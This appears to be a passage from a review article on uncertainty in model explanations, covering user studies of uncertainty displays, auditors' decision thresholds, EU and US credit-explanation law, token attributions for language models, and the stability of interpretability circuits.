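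For each of 15 images, the researchers generated explanations using seven different numbers of perturbations, from about 3 to about 3,200. They then chose the LIME explanation with the best fidelity, a standard measure of how well the linear approximation matches the model, and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest quality score, which is based on the estimated mismatch between the approximation and the model.

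Participants misidentified 30.7% of the digits masked with BayesLIME and 25.7% of those masked with LIME (one-sided p = 0.028). The paper also gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for each rate, which is inconsistent with the p-value. With standard errors that small, a five-point difference would be far more significant. The p-value implies standard errors of nearly two points.

The experiment is modest evidence that an uncertainty estimate can help a developer choose a better explanation before anyone sees it. It doesn't show how people respond to the uncertainty, because no participant saw an interval, an attribution or a quality score.

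### Showing the uncertainty of the prediction

Experiments on the uncertainty of predictions are more common, and one of them gives a reason to be cautious about intervals of any kind. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, asked 190 people to estimate the monthly rents of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with help from a model. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw a probability distribution around it, in one of four forms:

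- a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of 80;
- a wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of 250;
- a skewed curve with the same spread as the wide one;
- a curve with two peaks and the same spread.

Participants who saw a distribution gave estimates closer to the model's prediction than those who saw none, whatever the distribution's shape or width. This is odd for the distribution with two peaks, because if the model predicts $3,000 and the peaks are near $2,750 and $3,250, a rent of $3,000 is less likely than a rent near either peak. Simply showing a distribution may have made the model look more credible.

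McGrath and colleagues measured only people's agreement with the model, not their accuracy. They also drew the distributions by hand to get the shapes they wanted. But if attribution intervals have a similar effect, even a wide interval could make people more willing to accept an explanation. One result suggests that training helps, since participants who knew about machine learning agreed with the model most when the distribution was a narrow bell curve.

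Ranges also raised trust among people who relied on a system for their own work. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Some drivers saw only average earnings, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles. The ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by making the tool's possible errors more visible.

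Drivers could compare these estimates with what they actually earned, and their trust depended on how accurate the estimates seemed. Someone who receives an attribution interval usually gets no such feedback. Alice will never learn how much her savings "truly" contributed to her rejection, so she can't find out from experience whether to trust the lender's intervals.

### Combining probabilities with explanations

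*Why not both?* (2025) tested whether explanations are still useful when people already know how confident a model is. According to its abstract, the experiment had 120 participants, though the methods section gives 112. They judged from census data whether each of 16 people earned more than $100,000 a year, saw the model's help, and could then change their answer. There were four levels of help:

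1. the model's prediction alone;
2. the prediction and its probability;
3. the same, plus the model's recall for each income group, meaning the share of people in that group whom it classifies correctly;
4. all of this, plus SHAP attributions for the person and average attributions for the model.

The model was right in 75% of cases. Participants were significantly more accurate than the model in every group except the one that saw only predictions, and neither recall rates nor attributions improved accuracy beyond the level reached with probabilities. The model's help was most useful when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly after participants saw the model's help, but the drop was significant only in the group shown attributions. The attributions may have led some participants to abandon correct answers.

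Attributions helped people understand the model. In a quiz afterwards, 64.3% of those who had seen them could name the feature that mattered most for a given person, while nobody in the other groups could. This gap isn't surprising, since the other groups had never seen an attribution. But participants who had seen attributions were also better at predicting the model's output for a new person and at working out which changes would reverse it. They were no better at spotting wrong predictions, which matters more to someone overseeing a model. However, the quiz had only two questions on this.

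Of the information shown in this experiment, the recall rates most resemble an interval around an attribution, because participants could use them to judge how far to rely on another number. They seem to have changed behaviour sensibly. The model's recall was 91% for people below the income threshold and much lower for people above it. When participants were unsure and the model confidently predicted a low income, those who knew the recall rates switched to the model's answer in 89% of decisions, compared with 60% for those who saw only the probability. When it confidently predicted a high income, the figures were 41% and 57%.

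These figures come from small numbers of decisions, without a significance test. The paper also sometimes confuses recall with precision, the share of the model's "low income" or "high income" predictions that are correct, and participants may have made the same mistake. Every attribution was shown as a single number, so the experiment can't show whether adding intervals would have led people to rely on attributions more selectively.

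Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared explanations of an answer with explanations of its uncertainty. They asked 208 people to judge claims with the help of a language model that checked each one against two documents. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, for example because the two documents disagreed. A control group read only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

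The experiment tested verbal explanations of uncertainty, which resemble uncertainty attributions, rather than intervals around an explanation. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whichever explanation they had seen and whether or not the model was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

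In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked a few people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The participants often read the documents and ignored the model and its explanations. The researchers then asked participants to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. A loan officer with Alice's full file might likewise pay little attention to attributions, with or without intervals.

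Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compares several kinds of explanation and includes the same experiment as a chapter, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The other chapters mainly develop explanations and ways to evaluate them.

### Explanations and professional users

Results are mixed even on whether explanations help. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding an explanation raised trust whether it was given as rules, a picture or text. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, reviews conflicting findings from earlier experiments. In one, SHAP improved people's decisions and their trust in sales predictions. In another, SHAP and LIME made a model easier to interpret but did not significantly improve trust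 or performance.

Some studies with promising titles vary whether people see an explanation. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) gave one group accuracy percentages and another group the same percentages with a visual explanation, so any difference between the groups could come from having a picture to look at rather than from the uncertainty. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that "interval" explanations made people rely on a system more, except when key features were hidden. But these intervals are ranges in counterfactual explanations rather than error bars. Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to change to alter the output.

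Research aimed at clinicians has also focused on other questions. The breast cancer study concerns explanations and the AI's confidence in its predictions, and *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* compares four kinds of explanation in clinical scenarios. No published experiment seems to have given clinicians, loan officers or auditors uncertainty intervals for attributions and measured whether their decisions improved.

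An experiment on showing people the uncertainty in attributions would need cases in which the model is sometimes wrong. Loan officers could review the same applications with the same attributions, with only half of the officers seeing intervals. The researchers would count separately how often each group followed good advice and how often it rejected bad advice. Suppose that intervals raised the share of bad advice rejected from 60% to 70%. The experiment would need about 360 decisions on bad advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. If the model were wrong in a fifth of cases, it would need about 1,800 decisions per group, and more if each officer made many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

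The researchers could show a third group intervals with widths shuffled between cases. If shuffled intervals changed decisions as much as real ones, officers would be responding to the presence of error bars and not to the information in them.

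## Use by auditors and by overseers of language models

An auditor who has an uncertainty interval for an attribution still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose she flags a lender's model for investigation if the attribution of a proxy feature, such as neighbourhood as a proxy for race, exceeds 0.05, and her estimate is 0.06. Whether she should flag the model depends on how uncertain the estimate is and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

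Assume that the error is normal and that the auditor had no reason beforehand to favour one value over another (a flat prior). The probability that the true attribution exceeds 0.05 is then

p = Φ((0.06 − 0.05) / standard error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If she flags the model, she raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p. If she doesn't, she misses a fault with probability p. When a missed fault costs four times as much as a false alarm, flagging is cheaper if 4p > 1 − p, which means p above 20%. When the costs are reversed, p has to be above 80%.

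| Standard error | Probability of exceeding 0.05 | Flag if a missed fault costs four times as much? | Flag if a false alarm costs four times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 69% | Yes | No |
| 0.005 | 98% | Yes | Yes |

The standard error therefore matters only in the last column. An auditor who mainly fears missing a fault would flag the model either way.

A more familiar rule is to flag a model only if the whole 95% interval lies above the threshold. With a standard error of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10, so the auditor would not flag the model. But this rule requires a 97.5% probability that the true value is above the threshold, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed fault, a ratio few auditors would choose deliberately.

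The flat prior matters most when the estimate is imprecise. If the auditor knows from earlier audits that this attribution is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across models, the two probabilities fall to 31% and 96%. Systematic error matters most when the estimate is precise. If the explainer overstates the attribution by 0.015, the correct probabilities are 40% and 16%, so the auditor's error is larger for the estimate that looked nearly conclusive.

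This calculation describes how an auditor should decide. Finding out whether professional auditors and AI evaluators decide this way would take evidence from real audits, not laboratory studies of the public.

### More queries, a slower explainer or no explanation

The auditor can also postpone the decision and make more queries. If a missed fault carries a loss of four units and a false alarm a loss of one, flagging the model at a 69% probability of a fault has an expected loss of 0.31 units. Even perfect knowledge of the attribution would reduce her expected loss by no more than that. If the losses are reversed, she leaves the model alone at an expected loss of 0.69 units, and more queries are worth more to her. Cutting the standard error from 0.02 to 0.005 takes 16 times as many queries in total. Estimating the standard error takes no extra queries, because Merrick and Taly's formula reuses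 attributions the explainer has already computed.

More queries don't help if the attribution came from a fast explainer that imitates a slow one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, use an uncertainty estimate to decide which cases need the slower method. They tried two estimates:

- **Disagreement:** train the fast explainer 20 times with different random seeds and average the variance of the attributions.
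- **Predicted error:** train another model to predict how far the fast explanation will be from a slower one.

The user chooses what share of cases will keep the fast explanation. The paper calls this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval. The remaining cases, which are the most uncertain, get a weighted average of the fast explanation and one based on random sampling. In one setting, the sampling method tries 12 orders of the features, which takes 1,201 runs of the model for a review of 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

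The average of a fast explanation and a sampled one can be more accurate than either. Suppose the fast explainer has a mean squared error of 0.04, the sampling method has 0.01, and their errors are unrelated. Giving the fast explanation a weight of 20% reduces the error to 0.008. On two of the four datasets, the sampled explanations were less accurate than the fast ones, but averaging the two still improved on the fast ones.

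In one example, a language model classified a lukewarm review of a pizzeria as negative. The fast explainer missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly marked "Better than". The combined explanation found "not amazing" and reduced the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

The same uncertainty estimates allow a third response, which is to give no explanation for the doubtful cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report how accurate the fast explanations are if users see only the more certain half:

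| Data | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, more certain half |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | Below 0.003 |
| News articles | 0.032 | Below 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | Below 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | Below 0.007 |

The gain was large for census income and toxic text but modest for news. These figures are averages over the cases whose explanations were kept, so a few of those explanations could still be poor.

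Each uncertainty estimate can also be misleading. Explainers trained with different seeds can share an error, as retrained models can, and comparing them won't reveal it. The error predictor learns from noisy sampled explanations, so it may mark an accurate fast explanation as doubtful because the sampling was noisy for that case.

Withholding an explanation may suit an auditor checking thousands of decisions, but a lender that must give rejected applicants reasons doesn't have that option.

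### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules on credit denial expressly require anyone to state how uncertain an explanation is. Three articles of the AI Act come closest:

- *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, covers transparency. A high-risk system must come with instructions that state its accuracy, including the metrics used, and its known limitations. "Where applicable", they must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
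- *Article 14*, in the same Commission edition, covers human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to override it, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- *Article 86*, also in the Commission's edition, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system used for decisions about people, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

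Article 13 refers to the accuracy of the system, so a lender could report how often its model predicts defaults correctly and leave out how much its explanations vary. A regulator could argue that nobody can interpret an output correctly with a tool whose own error is unknown, but Article 14 doesn't state this explicitly. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That aim gives some support to disclosing uncertainty, since an applicant who knew that the top-ranked reason she was given might change if the explanation were rerun would have grounds to question it.

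Much of this is not yet in force. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for such systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

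The right to an explanation applies from a different date, 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what an applicant can demand in the meantime. Even after December 2027, a private lender's existing model may stay outside the Act, because the high-risk rules will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly.

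US law is more specific about the reasons themselves. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In a circular about AI and complex credit models, the CFPB added that lenders may not pick reasons from its sample checklist unless they are the specific and accurate reasons for the rejection.

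The commentary leaves the method open and describes two that are acceptable for a credit score. Both compare the points that an applicant gets for each factor with an average. One uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses applicants who passed or only just passed the minimum score, specifically those "at or slightly above" it. For a score that simply adds up points, these are marginal SHAP values with two different backgrounds, and they can disagree:

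| Factor | Alice's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 20 | 35 | 32 |
| Income | 30 | 38 | 45 |

Alice's biggest shortfall is in savings when she is compared with all applicants (15 points, against 8 for income), but in income when she is compared with those who just passed (15 points, against 12 for savings). Both answers are exact, and the lender may use either method.

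Sampling error is harder to reconcile with the commentary. If a lender's explainer gives Alice three reasons on one run and three entirely different ones on the next, the lender can hardly claim that both lists contain the principal reasons. The commentary doesn't require lenders to check for this, but a lender could use a ranking test to see which reasons are stable across runs before sending the letter.

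The latest changes to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists none that affect the reasons for denial. The changes remove the "effects test", also called disparate impact, under which a practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. This may reduce a US lender's legal risk from missing a proxy, so its own auditors may want a higher probability that a feature is a proxy before they flag it.

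### Prompts and random responses

For a language model, the features are often the tokens of the prompt, and an attribution estimates how much each one influenced the response. *TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates a Shapley value for every token. It always tests removing each token on its own, then adds random combinations. Because some of the combinations are fixed in advance, the usual standard error for a random sample would need adjustment.

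Language models add a second source of randomness because they usually draw each response at random. Suppose a model recommends rejecting Alice in 60% of its responses if the prompt mentions a gap in her employment, and in 45% if it doesn't. Mentioning the gap therefore raises the probability of rejection by 0.15. An auditor who collects 100 responses to each prompt would estimate this effect with a standard error of 0.07, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.29.

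The reasoning behind Merrick and Taly's interval also applies here. If the explainer draws a new combination of tokens and generates new responses for every comparison, the spread of the results reflects both kinds of randomness, and the ordinary formula accounts for both. But if it reuses a single response to the full prompt for every comparison, any peculiarity of that response affects all of them, and averaging doesn't remove it.

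When a model's responses are random, a precise attribution can require many of them. Even if mentioning the gap had the same effect whatever else the prompt contained, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 750 comparisons, or 1,500 responses, for this one phrase. An auditor who can read the model's probabilities directly doesn't need to sample repeatedly when the answer is a single word. The probabilities must be precise, though, because rounding them can lower coverage, as it did in the earlier test on short utterances.

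Another way to remove the randomness is to make the model always choose its most probable answer, but that changes the quantity being estimated. In the example, the model would always recommend rejection when the prompt mentions the gap and never when it doesn't, so the effect would be 1 instead of 0.15. A zero-width interval at 1 would be correct for this setting but badly misleading about the system that applicants face.

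*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling combinations by computing exact Shapley values, which link tokens in a response to the context they came from. The values are exact for a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar passages and the tokens that followed them, but they describe the language model only as far as the two models agree.

### Attributions inside a language model

Overseers of language models may care more about the model's internal mechanism than about the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for a particular ability. To score an edge (a connection between two components), they run the model on a normal prompt and again with that edge carrying the signal from an altered prompt. The change in the output is the edge's attribution. They average each edge's attribution over many prompts and keep the edges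 with the strongest scores as the circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these attributions and circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, which are far smaller than the models that most need oversight. The models had three tasks: choosing the right name in a short story, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than another.

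When the exact attribution of every edge in GPT-2 small was computed for each prompt, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half of the mean. With a faster approximation based on gradients, it often exceeded the mean. This variation alone doesn't make the average unreliable, because with 400 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 2.5% of the mean. The exact attributions contain no error for their own prompt, so their spread reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt.

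Circuits are less stable because an edge is either in or out, and a small change in its average score can move it across the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and found a circuit each time. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges in both, divided by the number in either:

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Share of prompts on which circuit and full model disagree |
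|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an overlap of 0.561 means that they share about 72.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones. The paper suggests that the mechanism is sensitive to sampling noise but fairly robust to changes in the prompts' content. But newly generated prompts have sampling noise too. If those datasets were the same size as the original, their circuits should have differed about as much as the resampled ones did, so something else, such as dataset size, probably contributed. The last column isn't directly comparable either, because the paraphrasing test left out the verb task, on which circuits from one Llama model disagreed with the full model about three quarters of the time.

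The researchers' choices mattered even more than the data. On the task with years, they tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, but the most typical of these circuits had an overlap with the others that ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. As with near-optimal models, equally good circuits can support different explanations. Resampling the prompts under one setting wouldn't reveal this.

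Some of the circuits matched the full model too poorly for their stability to matter much. On the task with names, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. An overseer should check that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour before assessing its stability.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of the averages in the table reaches that level. The threshold has no associated error rate, and an overseer can't tell from one score for a whole circuit which edges are stable.

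Suppose an overseer plans to monitor one edge, and it appears in 69 of 100 resampled circuits. If the cutoff is fixed and the assumptions in the auditor's example hold, this share is roughly the probability that the edge's average score over all such prompts is above the cutoff. The overseer can therefore weigh the effort wasted on monitoring a useless edge against the harm of ignoring an important one, as the auditor does.

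This probability doesn't account for any systematic error in the fast approximation, but the overseer can check a single edge with the exact method. That method takes two model runs per edge and prompt, so checking one edge on 500 prompts takes 1,000 runs, compared with 10 million for 10,000 edges.
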